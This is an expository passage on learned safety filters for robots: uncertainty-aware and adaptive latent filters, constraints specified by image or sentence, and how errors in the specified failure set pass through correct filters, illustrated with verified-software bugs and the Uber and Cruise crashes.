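Even with complete observations, a world model can predict wrongly when its training data doesn't cover what happens next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, gives the example of a simulated vehicle whose training data contained no examples of it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted what would happen if the vehicle entered that region, the predicted images showed it jumping out to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the vehicle drive in.

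The UNISafe method trains an *ensemble*, a group of several extra neural networks that each predict the next latent state. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random values. Their predictions are usually similar in situations like those in the training data, but often differ elsewhere because the data doesn't force them to match.

Each member predicts a centre and a spread for the next latent state. A wide spread may only mean that the outcome is random, so UNISafe tries to measure disagreement separately from randomness:

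u = H(all the predictions combined) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is a version of entropy that a computer can calculate quickly for bell-shaped predictions. For two members that predict a single number with the same spread σ, and whose centres are a distance d apart, the formula becomes

u = log 2 − log(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²))

If the centres coincide, u is 0, however wide the spread is. If they are 4σ apart, u is 0.675, close to its maximum of 0.693.

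UNISafe then adds high disagreement to the failure set by changing the margin:

new margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

The constant κ is positive and only sets the scale. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. The reachability computation treats both cases as failures, so the fallback policy steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

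To set ε, the researchers apply conformal prediction to recordings the ensemble wasn't trained on. This limits how often the filter treats familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses, because nobody has a representative sample of those.

The first test of UNISafe used a simulated car that had to stay within 0.6 m of a centre line. The 1,000 recordings used for training contained no failures. Compared with the exact answer, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. These results depended heavily on ε, and raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%.

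In another test, the filter checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar, ignoring the action that led to it, and recognised 56% of unsafe states. A world model can predict a familiar scene even when the action is unfamiliar, as with the vehicle that jumped to safety.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. These are some of the results from 1,000 starting positions:

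| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler disagreement score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original latent filter, but it overrode about five times as many actions. The simpler score in the bottom row, the variance of the predicted centres, gave slightly fewer failures but left many more attempts unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game of removing blocks from a tower, UNISafe also had a lower failure rate than the original filter in 50 replays of runs that had ended in a collapse.

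UNISafe would probably miss the rice in the opaque bottle. Half of those recordings used a full bottle and half an empty one, so every ensemble member could learn to predict the same wide range of outcomes. Their predictions would then agree, and u would be low. The formula for u deliberately excludes randomness, and a spill looks random when the model's observations don't show the rice.

Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that a world model can be wrong about a situation that resembles its training data, and that the ensemble, which is separate from the world model, may not reflect the model's true uncertainty.

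### A familiar scene with different physics

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested what happens when the world model is wrong. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. With UNISafe as its filter, the car hit an obstacle.

UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the slippery region than outside. The ensemble members had all learned how the car moved in training, and they all wrongly predicted that it would move the same way again.

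A filter can also monitor its own mistakes while the robot is working. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, developed a method of this kind called ACoFi. Before each action, the filter computes a value Q for that action. After the action, it uses the new observation to compute a revised value R. If R is lower, the first estimate was too optimistic, and the score is the difference:

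s = max(Q − R, 0)

ACoFi raises the threshold for overriding the task controller based on these scores. Suppose the original threshold is 0.1, recent scores give a safety allowance q of 0.6, the current margin is 3, and the discount factor is 0.98. The new threshold is then 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 3, or about 0.76.

To choose q, the filter uses *adaptive conformal inference*, a form of conformal prediction that corrects itself as new data arrive. The engineer chooses a target error rate α, such as 20%, where an error means that a score was larger than q. The filter sets q so that a share α_t of past scores exceed it, and after each step it updates that share:

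α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − error)

Here error is 1 if the latest score exceeded q and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α_t by 0.04, which tends to raise q, and a step without an error raises α_t by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error. After 600 steps, the error rate is guaranteed to be within 2.8 percentage points of 20% even if conditions have changed, a guarantee that ordinary conformal prediction doesn't provide.

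Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car with random disturbances to its speed and steering. They counted the steps on which the learned value function rated the car's state as unsafe, in runs of about 600 steps:

| Disturbance | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

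In a more complicated driving task, with runs of 1,000 steps, the count fell from 140.1 with a fixed threshold to 19.9 with ACoFi at a target error rate of 10%. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with ACoFi, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 5.92 with no filter.

These counts come from the same learned value function whose mistakes ACoFi is meant to correct, not from collisions, so they leave out any state that the function wrongly rates as safe. The guarantee has the same limitation because it covers the difference between two of the filter's own estimates. Huriot and colleagues describe it as a soft guarantee.

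In Cao and Bansal's slippery region, both estimates were wrong in the same direction. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered, because R was no lower than Q. The filter estimated that the car was getting safer. The threshold didn't rise, and the car hit the obstacle.

### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's error directly. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state, ẑ. When the next image arrives, the encoder computes the latent state again, this time using the image, to give z. The prediction error is the distance between them:

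e = ‖z − ẑ‖

In the slippery region the car moved farther than the model had predicted, so e rose sharply as soon as it entered.

The filter uses adaptive conformal inference to turn recent errors into a radius. It then finds the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of the next predicted state, and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.40, the value falls by 0.5 for each unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter intervenes at 0.15 or below. With a radius of 0.2, the lowest value is 0.30 and the filter allows the action. If larger errors increase the radius to 0.6, the lowest value is 0.10 and the filter intervenes. In the test, the filter intervened early enough for the car to steer around the obstacle.

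A very large radius would include latent states that don't correspond to any possible scene, so the filter limits the radius to a maximum set from earlier recordings. It starts each run at this maximum and can reduce the radius if the predictions prove accurate.

The researchers tested the filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 throws that had missed and 20 that had succeeded under each of three conditions, with four filters, for a total of 480 runs:

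- Under ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many of the misses.
- When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the original latent filter and ACoFi prevented few misses. UNISafe and the new filter prevented many, since the sudden movement was unlike the training data.
- When the world model received images that were ten steps old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many misses as the new one. Cao and Bansal suggest that old images still look familiar, so UNISafe responds too weakly.

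In one simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers delayed the images or changed the length of the world model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures. But it often left the arm stuck, and Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task more often. Their filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 18 for the others, but that is still fast enough for an arm that receives 15 commands a second.

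Its mathematical guarantee is weak at the settings used on the real arm. In a run of T steps, there is a 75% probability that the prediction error will exceed the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the recordings used to set the maximum radius, which may not be true once the filter starts changing the robot's actions. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is not formally guaranteed to be safe.

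The filter can only react to a prediction error after it has happened. The car's first errors came while it still had room to turn, but if a robot's first wrong prediction is that a shelf will hold a heavy pot, the pot will already be falling when the error appears.

Prediction error also can't reveal what the encoder leaves out. The maze's ordinary world model gave almost the same latent state wherever the block was. As the ball rolled towards the block, the predicted and encoded latent states could match closely, and the error would stay small until the ball hit the block.

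## Constraints given at run time by an image or a sentence

Each latent filter described so far has one failure set, which its designers fix before training. A filter trained to prevent spilled sweets won't keep a robot out of a puddle of coffee. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues) includes coffee spills and areas behind caution tape among its hazards, and no designer can know in advance where either will appear. Users also want different things. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a nurse asks a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. The same user may also reverse a request, for example by asking a robot to sweep clutter into a corner of the table that it previously had to keep clear.

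Training a new filter for each request takes too long. Tabbara and colleagues needed three to five days for each of theirs. Santos and colleagues instead redo the reachability computation whenever the failure set changes, which is practical because a robot moving on a flat floor has few state variables. Redoing it isn't practical for a latent state, which has hundreds of numbers. The alternative is to train one filter in advance on many possible constraints and let the user pick a constraint at run time.

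### A picture of the state to avoid

In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user specifies a constraint by supplying a picture of it. The world model's encoder turns the picture into a latent state z_c, and the filter treats latent states similar to z_c as failures.

Raw latent states are a poor basis for this comparison, because two scenes may have similar latent states for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the pose of the arm. A small network called a projector therefore converts each latent state z into another vector, p(z), that keeps only the features relevant to failure. The filter compares two of these vectors by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With the signs arranged as in earlier sections, the margin function is

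ℓ(z; z_c) = s − similarity of p(z) and p(z_c)

where s is a cut-off. If s is 0.8, a scene with a similarity of 0.6 has a margin of 0.2 and is safe. A scene with a similarity of 0.9 has a margin of −0.1 and is a failure.

The projector learns from pairs of images, each with a target similarity. For a simulated car, the target was highest when both images showed the car in the same place and fell as the distance between its two positions grew, whichever way the car was facing. Conformal prediction then set the cut-off from pairs labelled as close enough to count as the same failure. In the main test, these were pairs in which the car's positions were less than 0.5 m apart, and the cut-off had to include 99.5% of them.

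The safety value function takes both latent states as input, V(z; z_c). For each imagined training run, the software picks a random image from the world model's recordings and treats it as the failure to avoid, so the recordings of the car needed no failure labels.

A user can enlarge or shrink the failure set by changing the cut-off, without training a new filter. Adding a constant to the margin everywhere adds the same constant to V, because every minimum and maximum in the reachability equation shifts by that amount. The adjustment is exact only if V is exact, and the calibration doesn't cover errors in the learned V.

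### How much the flexibility costs

Agrawal and colleagues compared their filter with several others on the simulated car. The filters built for one constraint had to avoid a circle of radius 0.5 m in the middle of the area, and the adaptable ones faced 50 different constraints. The published error rates are consistent with each other only if "safe" is the positive class, which gives these figures:

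| Filter | Unsafe states missed | Safe states refused | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position, one circle | 3.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% |
| Exact position, any circle | 5.0% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| Images, classifier for one circle | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| Images, similarity to one picture | 8.0% | 2.8% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe, similarity to any picture | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |

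AnySafe missed twice as many unsafe states as the classifier trained for one circle. A filter that measured similarity to a single fixed picture missed almost as many as AnySafe, so most of the extra misses seem to come from replacing the classifier with a similarity score, and few from handling many constraints. Without its projector, AnySafe missed nearly half the unsafe states.

To test whether calibration controls the size of the failure set, Agrawal and colleagues set the cut-off from three datasets. Each used a different distance for deciding whether two positions counted as the same failure:

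| Distance used in the labels | Average closest approach | Unsafe states missed | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.377 m | 14.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.4 m | 0.477 m | 11.1% | 88.0% |
| 0.5 m | 0.569 m | 8.2% | 92.4% |

The car kept farther away when the labels used a larger distance, so the calibration worked as intended. The paper also claims that the closest approach stayed above the chosen distance plus 0.1, but all three averages fall slightly short of that. The 0.1 isn't a distance in metres anyway, because the filter added it to a similarity threshold. The car also entered the forbidden circle in roughly one run in ten, which the averages don't show.

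The researchers then used a real robot arm to sweep chocolates across a table with a brush. They replayed 30 recorded sweeps that headed for a forbidden region, and the chocolates came closer to it than the threshold less than 2% of the time. For comparison, they trained three ordinary latent filters, each for one region of the table. When a new picture showed chocolates between two of those regions, only AnySafe detected the danger. The projector needed 300 recordings labelled with the chocolates' positions, and the method assumes that the user's picture resembles the world model's training images.

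### A sentence that changes the latent state

Many robots accept written instructions, but adding a safety rule to the instruction doesn't work reliably. When Tabbara and colleagues told π0.5, a vision-language-action model, not to hit or grasp any object, it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a white box on the way.

They therefore trained a separate filter that takes the sentence as an input. The vision-language part of π0.5 processes two camera views, the sentence and the robot's own sensor readings together. It produces 968 vectors, which the filter averages into a latent state of 2,048 numbers. Because the sentence affects this latent state, the same scene can have a high value under "avoid the milk box" and a low one under "avoid the wine bottle".

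Learning those values requires a margin for each sentence. Tabbara and colleagues hoped a vision-language model could supply the labels. This would allow constraints that are hard to measure, such as not spilling a liquid. They built a test set of 5,000 simulated recordings, each paired with a sentence naming one or two objects to avoid. The simulator logged the arm's distance from the possible obstacles at every frame, and 88.6% of the recordings contained a violation.

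The models weren't reliable enough at spotting failures in single pictures. Showing them ten consecutive frames didn't help, and the most accurate model caught only 38% of the clips that contained a failure. It also often got basic facts about a scene wrong, and correctly identified the object in the gripper only 74% of the time. The filter therefore learned from simulator distances, so it has so far learned only constraints that a program could already measure. For "avoid the milk box", the margin was the distance from the milk box to the arm or anything it held, minus 2 cm.

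The filter was far from reliable even for those. In 50 scenes where the arm had to move a block past obstacles, it cut collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72% of runs, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. A version that received exact object positions and an explicit code for the constraint still collided in 46% and 48% of runs on the two tasks, so misunderstood sentences can't explain most of the failures.

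A separate test showed whether the sentence made a difference. Each scene had one object named in the sentence and one that the robot was free to touch. The controller drove the arm towards each in turn. An ideal filter would never let the arm touch the named object and would always let it touch the other:

| Task | Objects | Touched named object | Touched unnamed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Seen in training | 26% | 74% |
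| Moving a block | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping | Seen in training | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | New | 56% | 70% |

With familiar objects, the sentence clearly changed the filter's behavior. In the block-moving task, the gap between the two columns fell from 48 percentage points to 8 when the objects were new, so the sentence made little difference. Tabbara and colleagues describe the overall result as partial transfer, which seems to overstate the result for that task. The objects were also new only to the filter, since π0.5's own training data probably included similar ones.

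In a stacking task, the sentence named the next block to grasp. The filter got the order right in 80% of runs with three blocks, and in 82% when two of the blocks had new colours. However, only two of the three blocks were loose, and the nearer one was always the wrong choice at the start, so a filter that always steered towards the farther block would succeed without using the sentence. With four blocks, the filter got the order right in 64% of runs with familiar colours and 44% with new ones.

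### A judgement turned into a shape

In both of these methods, the constraint exists only as numbers inside a network. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead converts a language model's judgement into a shape that a person can look at. The system first builds a three-dimensional map of the room from photographs with depth measurements and labels each object. For each object, it then asks GPT-4o separately whether each of twelve spatial relations, such as "above" or "around", would be dangerous for the item in the gripper. It repeats each question several times and takes a majority vote. For a cup of water near a laptop, the answers include the dangerous pair (laptop, above), an instruction to be cautious near the laptop, and a limit on rotating the cup.

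The software turns each pair into a *superquadric*, a family of smooth shapes that includes ellipsoids and rounded boxes. One simple version is

g = (x/a)⁴ + (y/b)⁴ + (z/c)⁴

where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the shape, and a, b and c are its half-lengths. The barrier function is h = g − 1, which is negative inside the shape. For "above", the software stretches the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach. If a is 0.2 m, a gripper 0.18 m to one side of the centre has h = 0.9⁴ − 1, or −0.34, so it is in the forbidden region. At 0.22 m, h is 0.46 and the position is allowed.

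An instruction to be cautious changes how fast h may fall. In one demonstration the limit was h²/4 instead of h², so the gripper could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast. The limit on rotation isn't guaranteed, because it is a penalty that the filter weighs against following the command.

Brunke and colleagues checked the language model against more than 50 constraints with known answers. When it listed all the constraints at once, it found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of those it proposed were correct. When it answered separate questions instead, it found 99%, and 60% of its proposals were correct. The other 40% were unnecessary constraints, which are false-unsafe errors. The researchers had adjusted their prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar room.

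On the real arm, the filter allowed no violations in 40 trajectories. With a filter that prevented only collisions, the arm spent 42% of its time violating constraints when it carried water near a laptop and books. But both figures measure violations only of the constraints that the language model generated. If the model had overlooked a hazard, the arm could have run into it without this counting as a violation.

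Feng and colleagues also produce a readable constraint, but from the user's own sentence. A language model fills in a form with the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. For "be quiet around the bed", leaving out turning speed, a suitable margin would be

ℓ = max{ distance to bed − buffer, speed limit − speed }

The maximum is negative only if the robot is both too close and too fast. Because the rule is explicit, a reader can check it. The paper's formula also subtracts the buffer from the speed term. With a buffer of 1 m and a limit of 0.3 m/s, that would rule out all forward motion near the bed. This is probably a notation error, but a similar error inside a neural network would be much harder to find.

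### A cup at the edge of a table

Suppose a user gives the robot a photograph of a cup at the edge of a table. She might mean "no cup there", "nothing there" or "no cup near any edge". All three forbid the scene in the photograph, but they disagree about others:

| New scene | "No cup there" | "Nothing there" | "No cup near any edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl in the same place | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
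| Cup at the opposite edge | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

In AnySafe, the projector's training targets determine the photograph's meaning before the user takes it. Targets based on the cup's position would produce the first meaning, targets based on the position of any object would produce the second, and targets based on the distance from the cup to the nearest edge would be needed for the third. The sweeping experiment used the positions of the chocolates, so a filter trained the same way on cups would allow a cup at the opposite edge.

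Calibration can't correct a projector whose similarities disagree with the user's labels. If the user labels cups at opposite edges as the same failure, but the projector gives them a low similarity, the cut-off has to drop until it includes them, and many harmless scenes will then count as failures too. The projector also can't recover anything the encoder has discarded because, as Mootz and colleagues note, it sits on top of a finished world model. If the latent state leaves out the cup, the projector can't distinguish the user's photograph from one of an empty table.

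The user has no rule to read, but she can test the filter with more photographs. The two scenes in the table would distinguish these three meanings if the margin is accurate for both. They wouldn't reveal a fourth meaning that she hadn't considered, such as "no cup with its handle over the edge".

A sentence such as "keep cups away from the edge of the table" would make the third meaning clear to a person. But Tabbara and colleagues' filter learned "avoid" only as a distance between the arm and a named object, not as a relation between two objects. It might keep the arm away from the cup instead, and the user would have to infer this from the robot's movements. In one stacking test, the sentence named a cube when the loose blocks were both cylinders. The filter still got the order right in 64% of runs, apparently by relying on colour, and nothing alerted the user to the mismatch. Tabbara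 and colleagues point out that the user's intent determines whether a filter should refuse in such a case or choose the closest match.

In Brunke and colleagues' system, the language model chooses the constraints from the names of the objects and a description of the scene. The user supplies no photograph or request about what to avoid. If the model returned (table, above) for a cup, the user could see from the list of constraints, or from the shape on the map, that the robot would be unable to carry the cup over any part of the table, and she could ask for that constraint to be removed. But the relations apply to whole objects, so an engineer might have to add a new shape, such as a strip along the table's border, to express a constraint on the edge alone.

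Feng and colleagues instruct their language model to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. This can help only if the model detects the ambiguity and asks about a case where the possible meanings differ. For the cup, it could ask whether a bowl in the same place would also be a problem.

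## How a specification error passes through a correct filter

If a filter uses the photograph of the cup to mark the wrong set of scenes as failures, its calculations can still all be correct. It will keep the robot out of F̂, the set it marked, but allow other scenes that the user wanted to rule out. The same can happen when F̂ comes from a hand-written list, a set of demonstrations or a classifier.

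### The missing premise

Suppose that every condition of a filter's theorem holds. The argument that the machine is safe then has three steps:

1. The filtered machine never enters F̂.
2. Every state in F* that the filtered machine can reach lies in F̂.
3. Therefore, the filtered machine never enters F*.

The theorem establishes step 1, but people want step 3. If R is the set of states that the filtered machine can reach, the theorem gives R ∩ F̂ = ∅ and the extra premise is R ∩ F* ⊆ F̂. Together they imply R ∩ F* = ∅, because a reachable state in F* would also have to be in F̂, which the theorem rules out.

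Because of the words "can reach", F̂ doesn't have to contain everything in F*. The engineer can leave out a pit behind the wall, since the car would have to go through the wall to fall in. But once step 1 holds, step 2 is true exactly when step 3 is, so assuming step 2 means assuming the conclusion. She has to show either that F̂ contains all of F* or that the machine can't reach the hazards she left out.

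No proof about the filter can do this for her. If people start walking along the foot of the car's wall, F* changes from d < 0 to d < 1. F̂ and every line of the proof stay the same, but step 2 is now false. A proof that is valid both before and after the change can't establish step 2, which was true only before.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge this dependence when they write that classical filters typically assume a known dynamics model and a "well-specified failure set".

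### A tabletop above the scanner

For example, a tall delivery robot with a flat front and a laser scanner 20 cm above the floor might be moving at 1 m/s towards a round table. The tabletop is 75 cm high and extends 60 cm out from a central column, but the scanner detects only the column. Gao and colleagues point out that what a robot can observe depends partly on where its sensors are placed and on the shape of its body.

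The engineer has defined failure as contact with anything the scanner detects. The margin ℓ is therefore x, the distance in metres from the front of the robot to the column. The robot can brake at 1 m/s², so V = x − v²/2. At 1 m/s, the filter will start braking about 0.5 m from the column. The robot hits the tabletop at 0.6 m, while it is still moving at full speed:

| Record | 1 s before impact | 0.2 s before | At impact | After the robot stops |
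|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gap to the tabletop | 1.0 m | 0.2 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Margin ℓ | 1.6 m | 0.8 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Safety value V | 1.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.6 m |
| Overrides so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test label, from scanner data | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Only the top row shows anything wrong, and the robot has no sensor for that quantity. The other rows all depend on F̂. The software computes V from ℓ, logs an override when V gets too low, and counts a violation when ℓ is negative. The collision raises V from 0.1 m to 0.6 m because it stops the robot, so the robot appears safer in the log after hitting the table.

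A thousand such runs would produce a thousand collisions, but no recorded violations and perfect agreement with the test labels. The vehicle that overheated on the hot plate had the same problem, because its filter reported a good safety margin while it stayed there.

The collision would also produce a prediction error. The dynamics model predicts that the robot will move forward 10 cm in the next tenth of a second, but the robot doesn't move. A filter that compares predictions with observations would detect this error, but only at impact, and an engineer might mistake it for a stuck wheel.

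Suppose the scanner detects the hem of a curtain that the robot could safely push aside. The filter stops the robot, the overrides are logged, and somebody complains about a late delivery. Errors that make F̂ too large therefore get noticed, while omissions usually go unnoticed until there is an accident. An engineer who corrects F̂ only in response to complaints and override logs will keep removing states from it and rarely add any.

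### Four kinds of error

The table and its surroundings can illustrate four ways for F̂ to differ from F*:

| Error | Example | What the filter's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted hazard | F̂ leaves out the tabletop | Nothing |
| Misplaced boundary | F̂ includes the tabletop but puts its edge 10 cm too far back | An override that comes too late |
| Wrong variable | F̂ limits the robot's speed near the table, but a vase falls if the table tilts | Overrides that don't track the danger |
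| Over-wide set | F̂ includes the curtain | Refusals |

The misplaced boundary does less damage than the omission. The robot starts braking 0.4 m from the actual edge when it needs 0.5 m, so it hits the table at about 0.45 m/s instead of 1 m/s. A boundary placed too far out makes the set over-wide.

These kinds of error can overlap. F̂ leaves out the tabletop because the scanner doesn't measure height, so an engineer could also call this omission a wrong variable. The distinction helps her choose a repair, because she can correct a misplaced boundary by changing a number, but a wrong variable may require another sensor or new labels.

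An unsafe set that is too large usually causes delay rather than damage. Cao and Bansal point out that in their vase simulation, a stalled arm can try again, whereas toppling the vase is an irreversible failure.

However, the fallback policy may steer the robot into a real hazard to avoid a false one. Suppose a robot is crossing a landing with an unmarked staircase on its left, and its classifier mistakes a dark floor tile ahead for a hole. The fallback policy swerves left, and the robot falls down the stairs. Without this mistake, the robot would have driven straight past them. If F̂ had included the staircase, the fallback policy would have stopped or turned right.

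The filter can steer the robot into a real hazard even if F̂ includes every real hazard. If false hazards surround the robot, V may be negative whatever the robot does. The theorem then no longer applies, and the fallback policy chooses the least negative value. If the classifier gives the imaginary hole −0.8 and the real staircase −0.3, the policy steers the robot toward the staircase.

### Bugs in verified software

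*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined what goes wrong in programs with correct proofs. It covered three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or, in some designs, when a computer crashes. Each system had a machine-checked proof that it met its specification.

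The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it. Their test software duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted writes to disk and produced spurious system errors. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols the proofs covered, which keep the copies consistent. Eleven were in or around the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools and their supporting files, and two were in specifications.

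One specification bug concerned repeated requests. If a client sends IronFleet a request to add 1 to a counter and receives no reply, it sends the request again. IronFleet's server correctly ignored the repeat, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification, even though it could now count one request twice. A tool that disabled pieces of code at random and reran the verification also found the gap, after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function.

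IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about this and that their definition of correctness didn't include it. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The disagreement was therefore about what the system should do, which corresponds to F*, and the proof couldn't settle it.

The other specification bug was in a photo-sharing test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that whenever a post announced a photograph, the photograph was there. By mistake, it checked for the post again, so the test always passed. The scanner's test labels have a similar flaw, because using them checks F̂ against itself.

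The 11 bugs around the connecting code are more like errors in a filter's model of its surroundings. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used one that could lose or duplicate messages. So only two of the 16 bugs directly illustrate the missing premise. Neither made the existing servers return wrong answers, because the servers did more than their specifications required.

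Like a safety filter's proof, these proofs hold only relative to a definition that someone supplied. But the three systems were research prototypes, and people could read their specifications as text, which they can't do with a failure set inside a neural network. The count of 16 may also leave out bugs the researchers didn't find.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system never identified her as a pedestrian, because she wasn't at a crosswalk and the design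 didn't consider jaywalkers.

The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement. It then predicted that she would stay still or, if the classification persisted, travel along the next lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's path.

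The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, out of concern about false alarms. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel just before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

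We can use the car's recorded speeds to estimate how much those rules raised the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 m away. It would have needed about 27 m to stop at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², so it was already inside the unsafe set for a stationary obstacle. But if the brakes had reached that limit immediately, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. After the one-second wait, less than 4 m remained, and the same braking would have reduced its speed by only about 3 mph.

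If a failure set contains every collision regardless of speed, it gives a controller no basis for choosing a collision at 17 mph over one at 39 mph. Of the four errors, this is the use of the wrong variable, because injury depends on speed as well as contact. Uber later changed the system so that it would also brake to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

As in the tabletop example, the internal records showed little sign of trouble. The system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

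Uber's system only partly resembled a safety filter. It planned the car's movements itself, and its designers had not proved it safe. Its design did treat hitting a pedestrian as something to avoid, but the main gap was in its assumptions about where people would walk. In a filter, those assumptions would belong to the model of the surroundings, like the assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The NTSB also gave a different probable cause, which was that the human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

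### Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over and dragged her 20 feet under the car. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, so neither review was fully independent of the company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses both reports to reconstruct the sequence of events.

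The car's collision detector had misclassified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, Cruise's software tried to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that, despite its name, this is only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that, according to Exponent, the system had also failed to locate the woman and had the wrong position for the car itself.

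A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped only when a wheel spun because her body was resisting its motion. The software stopped the car because it treated the spin as a problem with the car's movement, not because it recognised that someone was underneath. Without the wheel spin, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

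This crash shows how a fallback policy can cause harm when its designers have assumed that it is safe. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the car apparently worked as designed. A hazard that designers omit can seem implausible to them. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

But a longer list might not have helped. A rule against moving with a person under the car works only if the software can detect the person, and the car's body hid much of that area from its sensors. Koopman argues that the car still had enough information to stay put, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was then hit and disappeared from view. An engineer could write this as a rule with memory, like the reset button for the robot cell. After a possible collision with a person, any movement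 would count as a failure until a remote operator approved it.

The slippery region in Cao and Bansal's 2026 experiment is a more recent case in which warning signals did not reveal a fault. It is a closer parallel than either road crash because it involved learned safety filters, but the fault was in the world model's dynamics, not in the failure set.

### Does every verified system have this problem?

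Nothing here is specific to safety filters. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes on the work by Fonseca and colleagues, says of specifications in general that their guarantees may be too weak or too strong. This does not make a filter's theorem any less valid.

But software engineers may have an advantage over designers of learned filters. Fonseca and colleagues found that the bugs were concentrated in parts that typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, which a person could review, whereas a classifier's failure set has no equivalent lines to read.

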